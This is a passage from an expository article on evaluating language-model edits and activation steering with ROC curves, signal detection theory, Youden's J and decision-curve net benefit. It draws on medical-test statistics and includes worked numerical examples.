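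A curve may also stop before it reaches any corner, for example because further training no longer changes the model. To calculate the area under it, the tester then has to extend it to the right-hand edge. If the strongest version of an edit has an intended change rate of 0.70 and a spillover rate of 0.15, extending the curve with a straight line to the top right corner gives an area 0.13 larger than extending it with a horizontal line, even though the measurements are the same. If the model samples its answers, the curve may not start at the origin either, because some responses will differ between two runs at strength zero.

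### When the area is a probability

The analogy with a medical test is exact if flips are *monotone*, meaning that once a response has changed, a stronger edit never changes it back. Each prompt then has a lowest strength at which it flips, which corresponds to a patient's blood test result, except that low values count as positive. Raising the edit strength is equivalent to raising a cutoff on these values. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen in-scope prompt flips at a lower strength than a randomly chosen control.

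Here is a small invented example:

| | Lowest strength at which each prompt flips |
|---|---|
| In-scope prompts | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Control prompts | 4, 5, 7, 8, never |

There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair an in-scope prompt with a control. The in-scope prompts that flip at strengths 1, 2 and 3 each flip before all five controls, which gives 15 pairs. The fourth flips at strength 6, before three of the controls, which adds 3 more. The area is therefore 18/20 = 0.90. The control that never flips is treated as flipping last, which is equivalent to extending the curve horizontally.

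As with J, a high area does not always mean the edit treats the two groups differently. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of "Yes" by 0.5 per unit of strength on every prompt. A prompt that starts at −2 will flip at strength 4, and one that starts at −4 will flip at strength 8. If the in-scope prompts start near 0 and the controls start well below it, the in-scope prompts will flip first even though the edit shifts every prompt equally. Testers can check for this by matching the two groups on their log-odds before the edit.

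They can also check whether flips are monotone by counting responses that change back between one strength and the next. If many do, the area no longer has this meaning, but each point on the curve is still a valid measurement of the model at that strength.

### Gated edits

ROC analysis applies literally to some edits because a classifier decides which prompts they affect. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced an editing method of this kind called SERAC, which stores each edit as text and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, a *scope classifier* estimates the probability that the prompt falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a separate small model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

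The classifier is a diagnostic test for scope. Each prompt has one score, and a different threshold would let more or fewer prompts through without changing any of the models. Mitchell and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy at 0.5, which gives these points on its ROC curves:

| Task and prompts | In-scope prompts that pass | Controls that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, easy prompts | 98.5% | 0.4% |
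| Question answering, hard prompts | 85.5% | 3.3% |
| Fact-checking, easy controls | 90.9% | 0.7% |
| Fact-checking, hard controls | 90.9% | 29.4% |

The hard controls are near controls, such as a question about a different ship from the one in the edit. The fact-checking classifier let them through about 40 times as often as the easy ones.

The edit's rates differ slightly from the classifier's because the small model can also make mistakes. The small model was right on 98.7% of hard in-scope questions, so about 0.855 × 0.987 = 84% of them should end up with the intended answer. The same calculation gives 98% for easy questions. The average of the two is 91.3%, the same success rate that Mitchell and colleagues report for the whole system. Nearly all the failures on hard questions therefore came from the classifier.

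The same paper plots "edit success" minus "drawdown" (its term for the spillover rate), which is an early use of informedness for model edits, though not under that name. With 75 simultaneous edits, this difference hardly fell for SERAC but was negative for two methods that change the model's weights.

Steering can also have a gate. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe an earlier method, CAST, that steers only when the model's hidden state is similar enough to a reference direction. Its similarity threshold has an ordinary ROC curve. Their own method replaces the yes-or-no decision with a graded one:

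new activation = (1 − h) × original activation + h × steered activation,

where h is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the text shows the unwanted behaviour. They trained the classifiers, one per layer, on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences.

This gate has no threshold to vary, so the trade-off curve again comes from varying the steering strength. The earlier caveats therefore apply to the whole curve, even though the classifier inside the edit has its own proper ROC curve.

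### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to tell a weak edit from a selective one when the tester has measured only a single strength. It describes an observer's performance with two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, which for an edit is the intended change rate. F is the false alarm rate, which for an edit is the spillover rate. The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal distribution below which that proportion of values falls, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.975) = 1.96.

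If the strengths at which prompts flip are normally distributed in each group, with the same spread, then d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread, and it stays the same however strong the edit is. The *criterion*, c, measures where the chosen strength falls relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means a cautious edit, which misses in-scope prompts more often than it disturbs controls. Psychologists call d′ *sensitivity*, which is confusing here because in medicine that word means the hit rate alone.

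For edit A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ = 2.12 and c = −0.22. The other columns also follow from the equal-spread assumption:

| | d′ | c | Highest possible J | Area | Intended change rate at 2% spillover | Intended change rate at 20% spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 2.12 | −0.22 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Edit B | 2.31 | +0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

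B separates the two groups slightly better than A, but the main difference is that the tester applied B more weakly. A's J of 0.70 is already close to its maximum. B's J is only 0.58, but a stronger version of B could reach 0.75, with an intended change rate of 0.88 and a spillover rate of 0.12. On these assumptions, B is the better edit at every spillover rate, and A has the higher J only because B was too weak to maximise J.

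That conclusion is uncertain. If the two edits' results are independent, the difference in d′ is 0.18 ± 0.47, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in c is 1.12 ± 0.23, so only the difference in caution is well established.

The assumption of equal spread also matters. For normal distributions, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line, whose slope is 1 only if the spreads are equal. If the slope for B were below 0.85, a stronger B would do worse than A at 20% spillover. One measured point is not enough to determine the slope. Joining each edit's point to the two corners with straight lines, another common way to get an area from one point, gives 0.85 for A and 0.79 for B, which reverses the ranking. An area calculated from one strength therefore depends as much on the assumed shape of the curve as on the edit.

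Still, d′ can distinguish edits that have the same J. Edits C and D both have a J of 0.20, but D's d′ is 0.76, while C's is infinite because C disturbed no controls. Adding half a count to each cell of C's table gives a d′ of about 2.4. If d′ is negative, no change of strength could make J positive under this model. Clark's honesty steering on Gemma-3-1B has a d′ of about −0.45 when calculated with the higher of the two reported figures for its control flips.

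### Steering a model's readiness to act

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) applied this theory to language models' decisions. Its test, FLIPACT, describes a physical situation and a tool and asks whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier is a good idea in a very dry room but a bad one in a dangerously wet room, so the model has to consider both the tool and the room. A fixed rule scores how much each action would help or harm, and the paper plots how often the model answers "Yes" against that score. The steepness of the fitted curve corresponds to d′, and the point where it crosses 50% corresponds to the criterion.

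Across 44 open models, larger models within a family were generally better at telling good actions from bad ones, but size did not determine the criterion, which measures how reluctant a model is to act. Two releases of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10 on a scale from −3 to 3, so the first was reluctant to act and the second too ready. Accuracy alone can hide this kind of difference. On When2Call, a test of when to use software tools, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma rarely called a tool and Phi called one on most questions.

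Dong and colleagues then steered models towards acting. Of 16 models, 11 became significantly more likely to call a tool on When2Call, but only four of those also passed checks against random directions and against directions for related behaviours such as refusal. The researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so this experiment does not establish that steering leaves d′ unchanged.

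The evidence is better for *distillation*, in which four models were trained to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies. The criterion moved towards acting in all four, and no model's ability to tell good actions from bad changed significantly. For two of the models, however, the data could not rule out a change large enough to matter. The steering strengths had also been chosen to keep discrimination stable. More convincingly, the area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.02 of its original value on five other benchmarks that were not used to choose the strengths.

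These figures describe the model's decisions, not the changes an edit makes, but the two are closely related. Suppose the purpose of the edit is to make a model act when action is warranted. Questions where it should act are then in scope, and the others are controls. When half the questions are of each kind, J, calculated from net changes, is twice the gain in accuracy:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy | J as an edit |
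|---|---|---|
| Steering, five models on When2Call | −3.8 to +0.5 points | −0.08 to +0.01 |
| Distillation, four models on FLIPACT | +1.4 to +4.5 points | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Training on correct answers, four models on FLIPACT | +17 to +24 points | 0.34 to 0.48 |

Steering the 24-billion-parameter Mistral, for example, raised tool calls by about 15 percentage points where they were warranted and by about 21 points where they were not. Moving a model's criterion is therefore not a selective edit, even when it does not change d′. Training on correct answers was far more selective on FLIPACT, but the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks.

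Dong and colleagues also found a clear case of unequal spread. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's d′ on the QuestBench benchmark rose by 0.72, while the area under the curve hardly changed. The original model's curve had a slope of 1.42, so the shift in criterion alone would raise d′ by about 0.68. Anyone who compared d′ at only one point before and after distillation would have concluded that the model had become better at the task.

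Other kinds of training do change discrimination. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and versions of them trained as assistants whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The assistant training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, although simple classifiers could still separate the two kinds of text using the models' internal activations. The training also improved several models' answers about whether negated statements were true. A tester should therefore measure d′ after an edit and not assume that only the criterion has moved.

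### Twenty-three methods on eleven measures

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* is the broadest published comparison of steering across strengths. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths. They used each method to try to make the model mention a given concept in its answers, and a judge model scored how clearly it did so on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures covered side effects in areas including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals.

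Stronger steering generally had more side effects. No activation steering method expressed the concept more clearly than a written instruction did without also having greater average side effects. The instruction, which the paper calls Prompt Steering, came from another language model and went in front of each question. These results for the smaller model come from English prompts, and all three scores have a range of 2 points:

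| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR (learned steering, all layers) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS (learned multi-step steering) | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| S-PSR (learned steering, one layer) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Prompt Steering is better than S-PSR on every column, with a larger gain and smaller losses. It is not better than A-PSR on every column, because A-PSR expressed the concept more clearly. Prompt Steering also has only one strength in this comparison, so someone who needs a stronger effect cannot get it by choosing a higher setting.

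The overall finding depends little on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method had both a stronger effect and a lower average side effect than Prompt Steering. When all sets of weights were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws on either model produced no such method. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

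The individual measures nevertheless rank the methods differently. In the table, FLAS lost more relevance than S-PSR but much less fluency. Rankings agreed better on the larger model, except that the rate of refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other measures. A method that scores well on ten measures could therefore still make a model refuse too many harmless requests.

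The side-effect score in these curves differs from spillover in two ways. First, nine of its measures use separate benchmark questions, which work like controls, but relevance and fluency are scored on the same answers that are supposed to mention the concept. These two therefore measure damage to in-scope responses, which the two-by-two table does not count. Second, the score is an average loss of performance, not a share of changed responses, so improvements can offset losses. Some weak steering did improve performance on side-effect measures.

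### Crossing curves

If one edit's curve is above another's everywhere, it is better at every spillover rate. When the curves cross, the total area can be misleading. Suppose a tester measures two adjustable edits, E and F:

| Spillover rate | Intended change rate, edit E | Intended change rate, edit F |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
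| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.80 for E and 0.88 for F, and the curves cross at about 9% spillover. About 85% of F's lead comes from spillover rates above 30%, which few people would accept in a model they use. When an edit must disturb no more than 2% of controls, E makes 2.5 times as many intended changes as F.

A *partial area* covers only the part of the plot where spillover is acceptable. Up to 10% spillover, the area is 0.049 for E and 0.036 for F. Dividing by the width of 0.10 gives average intended change rates of 0.49 and 0.36. The tester should set the limit before seeing the curves, because a limit of 30% would give F the larger area.

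Comparing edits at a single spillover rate is simpler than comparing areas under their curves, and the result is easier to explain. If no tested strength has exactly that rate, the tester can interpolate between two strengths with rates close to it. The tester can achieve the point halfway between them in practice by applying each strength to a random half of the prompts.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for steering against toxic text. They chose the strength of each method that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by no more than 5% and lowering accuracy on a general knowledge test by no more than 3%. The table shows how much toxicity remained:

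| | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA, a fixed steering vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST, with a threshold gate | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| CAA with the graded gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The graded gate improved CAA on all three models. CAST did better than ungated CAA on both Qwen models but far worse on Gemma, so a gate does not guarantee a better trade-off. The limits apply to average performance, not to the share of control responses that change, so they only approximate a fixed spillover rate.

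At low spillover rates, this kind of comparison needs many controls. If 9 of 900 controls change, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.9%. Edit E's curve is steep in this range, so an error of half a percentage point in the spillover rate would shift its intended change rate by about 12 points.

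## Choosing an edit strength and deciding whether to edit

The comparison of edits E and F assumes a 2% limit on spillover. Whether a developer should accept 2% or 10%, or leave the model unedited, depends on how much harm each disturbed response does and how often users send in-scope prompts. Doctors face a similar decision when a test result might justify treatment, and medical statisticians handle it by measuring benefits and harms in the same unit. Their papers are about patients, so applying their approach to edits, as this section does below, is an extrapolation.

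### Net benefit per prompt

Suppose each intended change brings a benefit P and each disturbed control does harm L. The *spillover weight*, w = L/P, is the harm of one disturbed control relative to the benefit of one intended change. If w is 0.2, the harm from five disturbed controls cancels the benefit of one intended change.

Let p be the in-scope share in use, t the intended change rate and s the spillover rate. Per prompt, an edit makes pt intended changes and (1 − p)s unwanted ones on average, so its *net benefit* is

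pt − (1 − p)sw.

Leaving the model unedited scores zero. Missed changes and preserved responses also count as zero, because the user gets the same response as before. With w = 1, the results for edits A and B are:

| In-scope share in use | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 − 0.180 = −0.090 | 0.060 − 0.018 = +0.042 |
| 1% | 0.009 − 0.198 = −0.189 | 0.006 − 0.020 = −0.014 |

B's score of 0.042 is equivalent to 42 intended changes per 1,000 prompts with no spillover. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the weight on false positives to an exchange rate. A wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars has to convert the costs before subtracting them from the income.

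The idea and informedness (J) both date from Peirce's 1884 article, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. According to *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011), Peirce called J the "science of the method" and the average profit per prediction the "utility of the method". This utility is the profit from correct positive predictions minus the loss from false ones, divided by the number of predictions. Dividing the utility by the profit from one correct positive prediction gives net benefit.

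### When an edit is better than none

Net benefit is positive only if pt is greater than (1 − p)sw. Dividing both sides by ps gives a condition on the positive likelihood ratio:

LR+ > w(1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side, c for short, is the weight w given to spillover multiplied by the number of out-of-scope prompts per in-scope prompt. With p = 0.1 and w = 1, c is 9. Edit A has the higher J, but its LR+ of 4.5 is below c, so it does more harm than good. Edit B has an LR+ of 30 and is worth making. With p = 0.01, c is 99 and neither edit is worth making.

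The same condition sets a minimum precision of w/(1 + w). If a disturbed answer does as much harm as an intended change does good, more than half of all changes must be intended. At an in-scope share of 10%, precision is 33% for A and 77% for B.

Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat. If treating a sick patient brings a profit P and treating a healthy one a loss L, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above L/(L + P). *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between.

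The in-scope share has similar thresholds for edits. With w = 1, the best of the available options is:

| In-scope share in use | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 3.2% | No edit |
| 3.2% to 37.5% | Edit B |
| 37.5% to 88.9% | Edit A |
| Above 88.9% | Make the change on every prompt |

The last row corresponds to treating every patient, which here means refusing every request. This would rarely make sense for a general chatbot, but it could be reasonable for a service that receives almost only dangerous requests.

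For other values of w, A is better than B when p/(1 − p) is greater than 0.6w, because A makes 0.30 more intended changes per in-scope prompt and 0.18 more unwanted ones per control. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for help building a weapon and the edit makes the model refuse. A is better if preventing one such answer is worth accepting more than about 600 needless refusals. If it is worth accepting between 33 and 600, B is better, and if it is worth accepting fewer than 33, neither edit is justified.

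These calculations need the spillover rate on the prompts that users send. With the more realistic mix of controls assumed earlier (99% distant), A disturbs about 2.4% of out-of-scope prompts and B about 0.23%. B's LR+ rises to about 260, so B passes even at an in-scope share of 1%, with a net benefit of +0.004. A's LR+ rises to 38, but A still fails. The mix of controls can therefore affect whether an edit seems worth making.

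### Decision curves

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposes plotting net benefit against the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This *threshold probability* reflects how the patient weighs false positives against false negatives. The plot also has lines for treating everybody and treating nobody, so readers can find their own threshold on the horizontal axis and see which option is best there.

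Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. In their invented example, 10% of the men have such a cancer, and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. For this doctor, the test has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men without any needless biopsies. Biopsying every man would have a net benefit of zero.

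For an edit, it is simpler to put w itself on the horizontal axis. At a fixed strength, net benefit then falls in a straight line as w rises. The table gives it per 1,000 prompts when 10% are in scope:

| Spillover cost, w | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +72 | +58 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +51 |
| 1 | −90 | +42 |
| 2 | −270 | +24 |
| 5 | −810 | −30 |

A is best when w is below about 0.19, B is best from there to 3.3, and making no edit is best above 3.3. The developer only needs to judge which of these ranges w is in.

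### The costs implied by informedness

Net benefit can also be written as p(t − cs), which equals pJ when c = 1. Choosing the edit with the highest J is therefore guaranteed to maximise net benefit only if w = p/(1 − p). Powers gives the same result using a single factor, the cost ratio multiplied by the ratio of negative to positive cases, which equals 1 for J.

J therefore implies a weight for spillover relative to intended changes, and that weight depends on how common in-scope prompts are. If they make up 10% of use, nine disturbed answers cancel out one intended change, and if they make up 1%, it takes 99. Few people would say that disturbing an unrelated answer does less harm if users rarely ask about the prime minister.

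Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes this objection about medical tests. Youden wrote that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, but Smits shows that this holds only when half of the population has the disease. In one invented example, a test has the same sensitivity and specificity in two populations, with prevalences of 25% and 75%. Maximizing J gives the same cut-off in both. Using that cut-off implies that one misclassified patient is as bad as three misclassified healthy people in the first population, and the reverse in the second. If the two errors were equally bad, the best cut-off would differ between the populations. Smits finds it hard to believe that an oncologist would weigh a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

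Smits accepts that J sometimes suits a health system. When a disease is rare, a positive screening result may only send the person to a doctor, so a false positive does little harm. When the disease is common, a positive result may lead to invasive treatment, so a false positive does serious harm. The weapons edit is perhaps comparable to the rare disease, since the requests are rare and a needless refusal is minor compared with a dangerous answer. For a factual correction, J seems to give far too little weight to false positives.

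Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted a model to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years, using data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of it in that time. J was highest when they classed people with a predicted risk above 30.6% as positive. That rule worked well for a doctor whose own treatment threshold was near 30.6%, but its net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everybody or nobody as the doctor's threshold moved away from that value.

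### How the best strength moves along the curve

Making an edit slightly stronger slightly raises both the intended change rate and the spillover rate. This is worthwhile as long as the first increase is more than c times the second. The best strength is therefore the point where the slope of the trade-off curve falls to c, the same rule that Rousson and Zumbrunn give for ROC curves. If in-scope prompts become rarer or spillover more harmful, c rises and the best edit is weaker.

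Edits E and F, whose curves cross at about 9% spillover, show how this works. The table gives the spillover rate at the best tested strength and, in brackets, the value of t − cs there, which is the net benefit divided by p:

| c | Edit E | Edit F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% (0.60) | 30% (0.80) |
| 1 | 10% (0.50) | 30% (0.65) |
| 3 | 2% (0.44) | 10% (0.35) |
| 9 | 2% (0.32) | 2% (0.02) |
| 15 | 2% (0.20) | No edit (0) |
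| 30 | No edit (0) | No edit (0) |

The row for c = 1 gives the strengths that maximise J. If the true c is 9, as it is for a 10% in-scope share and w = 1, using those strengths would be worse than not editing. E would score 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 and F would score 0.95 − 2.70 = −1.75. Weaker versions of both edits would still be better than no edit.

An edit can also pass the likelihood-ratio test and still be too strong, because the choice of strength depends on the slope of the curve, not on LR+. With c = 3, E has an LR+ of 6 at 10% spillover, so it is better than no edit, but its net benefit is almost 50% higher at 2% spillover.

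Edit A may also be too strong. Under the equal-spread signal detection model, the slope of A's curve at its tested strength is about 0.6, far below the required 9. A weaker version with an intended change rate of 51% and a spillover rate of 1.8% would have a net benefit of about +0.035. B's slope is about 8, so B is already near its best strength.

Under the same assumptions, some weak version of either edit is worth making, however rare in-scope prompts are. If 1% of prompts are in scope, the best version of B would change 20% of in-scope responses and disturb 0.08% of controls. That is less than one control in 900, so the 900 controls available are too few to test the model's prediction.

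Because real trade-off curves can dip, it is safer to calculate net benefit at every tested strength, including zero, and take the highest.

Other rules for choosing the "optimal" point can give different results from both J and net benefit. Powers mentions choosing the point closest to the perfect top left corner of the plot, which is not the same as choosing the point furthest above the diagonal. For edit E, the point closest to the corner has 30% spillover, the point with the highest J has 10%, and the point with the highest net benefit at c = 9 has 2%. The distance to the corner depends on the squares of the two error rates, which don't obviously measure the harm the errors do. A paper that calls a steering strength optimal should therefore state the rule used to choose it.

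### Strengths chosen on the test data

Whatever the rule, the chosen strength will look better than it is if the tester reports results from the same prompts used to choose it. It ranked first partly by luck, which will not carry over to new prompts.

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, used simulation to measure this effect for medical cut-offs. In their basic scenario, the best possible cut-off had a true sensitivity and specificity of 84%. They generated 2,000 studies of each size and picked the cut-off with the highest J in each. Both measures were typically about 90% with 40 people per study and about 86% with 200. An edit with a true J of 0.68 could similarly appear to have a J of about 0.80 in a small test.

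Even with 200 people, Leeflang and colleagues found a 27% chance of overestimating by more than five percentage points. When only 10% of people had the disease, the bias was larger for sensitivity (5.9 points) than for specificity (3.6 points), because sensitivity was estimated from fewer people. Test sets for edits often have fewer in-scope prompts than controls, so the intended change rate is probably inflated more than the specificity.

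Published studies show signs of the same bias. Across five systematic reviews, the diagnostic odds ratio was 1.71 times as high in studies that chose the cut-off from their own data as in studies that fixed it beforehand (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.82). *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* used samples drawn from a large database of real patients. Cut-offs chosen on samples of 100 overestimated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and those chosen on samples of 1,000 overestimated it by 1.8 points. Specificity was off by less than one point at every sample size.

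The remedy is to choose the edit strength on one set of prompts, then keep it fixed and report both rates from a second set. All paraphrases of a question should go into the same set, so that the test set doesn't contain reworded selection prompts. The steering layer, the judge's threshold and the editing method should also be chosen on the first set, because the more options the tester tries, the more likely one is to score well by chance.

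Splitting the prompts makes the estimates less precise. If edit B's test set had only 50 in-scope prompts and 450 controls, the interval around its J would widen from ± 0.10 to ± 0.14. *Cross-validation* uses the data more fully by repeatedly choosing the strength on most of the prompts and testing it on the rest. Leeflang and colleagues found that a version of this reduced the bias, though it sometimes made specificity look slightly too low. They suggest having at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without before choosing a cut-off from the data. Writing new test prompts for an edit is usually much easier than recruiting new patients.

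### Putting a number on the costs

The most common objection to net benefit is that nobody knows how much each outcome is worth. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, describes the profit and loss as impossible to measure in most applications. For an edit, neither a correct answer about the prime minister nor a changed answer about something else has a market price.

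However, calculating net benefit requires only the ratio of the two, and a rough value is often enough. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends estimating the ratio from common medical practice or plotting the results for a range of values. A developer could similarly ask how many changed answers to unrelated questions they would accept for one corrected answer.

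*Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* argues that every classification rule implies some cost ratio, even if nobody chose one, and recommends checking that it isn't absurd. The check is easy for edits, because releasing one implies that w is below LR+ × p/(1 − p). A developer who released edit A with an in-scope share of 1% would be accepting about 22 disturbed answers for each intended change. Anyone who finds that unreasonable has a reason not to release the edit, even without a precise value for w.

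The in-scope share, p, can be as uncertain as the weight given to spillover, w. When in-scope prompts are rare, overestimating p tenfold makes c about ten times too small, as would underestimating w tenfold. A sample of real user prompts would help estimate p but not w.

### Unequal harms and hard limits

If some disturbed answers are worse than others, w, the weight on spillover, should be their average harm. Suppose that one in 1,000 of edit B's unwanted changes is a dangerous answer with a harm of 1,000, and the rest each have a harm of 1. The average is then about 2, and B is still worth making at an in-scope share of 10%. If one in 300 is dangerous, the average is about 4.3 and B does more harm than good. The test found only 18 disturbed controls, far too few to distinguish these two cases.

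Wrong-direction changes need a separate penalty. The formula currently counts them as missed changes, which don't affect net benefit, even though they leave the user worse off than before. To account for this, the tester can subtract the product of p, the wrong-direction rate, and the harm from one such change.

For some kinds of spillover, a developer may prefer a *hard limit*, a rate that the edit must not exceed whatever its benefits. If the developer instead weighs spillover against benefits, large enough benefits can justify any amount of harm. An edit that made a model give out some dangerous instructions would be accepted as long as it also corrected enough facts. A hard limit rules this out, and nobody has to decide how many corrected facts would offset a dangerous instruction.

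Drug researchers use limits for the more practical reason that each false lead costs money to follow up. In *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays*, Zhang (2026) analysed a search for human genes that affect the hepatitis C virus. Requiring an estimated sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.90 at the point with the highest J gave 1,456 candidates. Zhang considered the false positive rate too high, so the analysis instead fixed specificity at 0.975 and required a sensitivity above 0.80, which left 1,008 candidates.

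When a limit decides which edits to accept, an edit just under it passes and one just over it fails, even if the second does far more good. The limit can also be arbitrary. *OptimalCutpoints*, a software package by Lopez-Raton and Rodriguez-Alvarez for choosing medical cut-offs, has settings for both a cost ratio and a fixed specificity. The default specificity is 0.85, which would allow an edit to disturb 15% of controls.

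A limit also has to allow for sampling error. Although 1% of 900 controls is nine, an edit can disturb no more than three of them if we want 95% confidence that spillover is below 1%. It seems reasonable to set limits for the few kinds of spillover that nobody would accept in exchange for other benefits, test for each kind with its own large set of controls, and use net benefit to choose among the edits that pass.

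### When the costs are unknown

Some statisticians would drop summaries such as J and F1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and concludes that all those based on classifying patients as positive or negative are *improper* at most treatment thresholds, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct ones. The exceptions are a threshold of 0.5, which matches accuracy's equal weighting of both kinds of error, and a threshold equal to the prevalence, which matches the weighting in J. F1 was the only measure to fail both of the review's criteria. The review recommends reporting net benefit with a decision curve, the area under the ROC curve and two plots of the predicted probabilities.

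The criticism of fixed thresholds also applies to edits, because J and accuracy each give spillover a fixed weight that may be wrong for the intended use. Most edits, however, provide no predicted probabilities to plot, because they either change a response or leave it alone without estimating the probability that the prompt is in scope.

The main defence of J is that researchers often have to evaluate a test before anybody knows how doctors will use it. Leeflang and colleagues note that researchers at this stage often prefer a criterion that gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Most papers on editing and steering are also written before anybody knows how their methods will be used, and those methods could end up in products with very different in-scope shares.

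Smits replies that a test at that stage doesn't need a cut-off yet, and that the area under the ROC curve is enough to judge whether the test is promising. For an edit, the area has the problems described earlier, but a paper can report both rates at every tested strength without recommending a particular strength. J is then a reasonable summary for readers who have no particular use in mind. A developer with a specific use in mind can calculate net benefit from the published rates, provided the controls resemble the prompts users will send.
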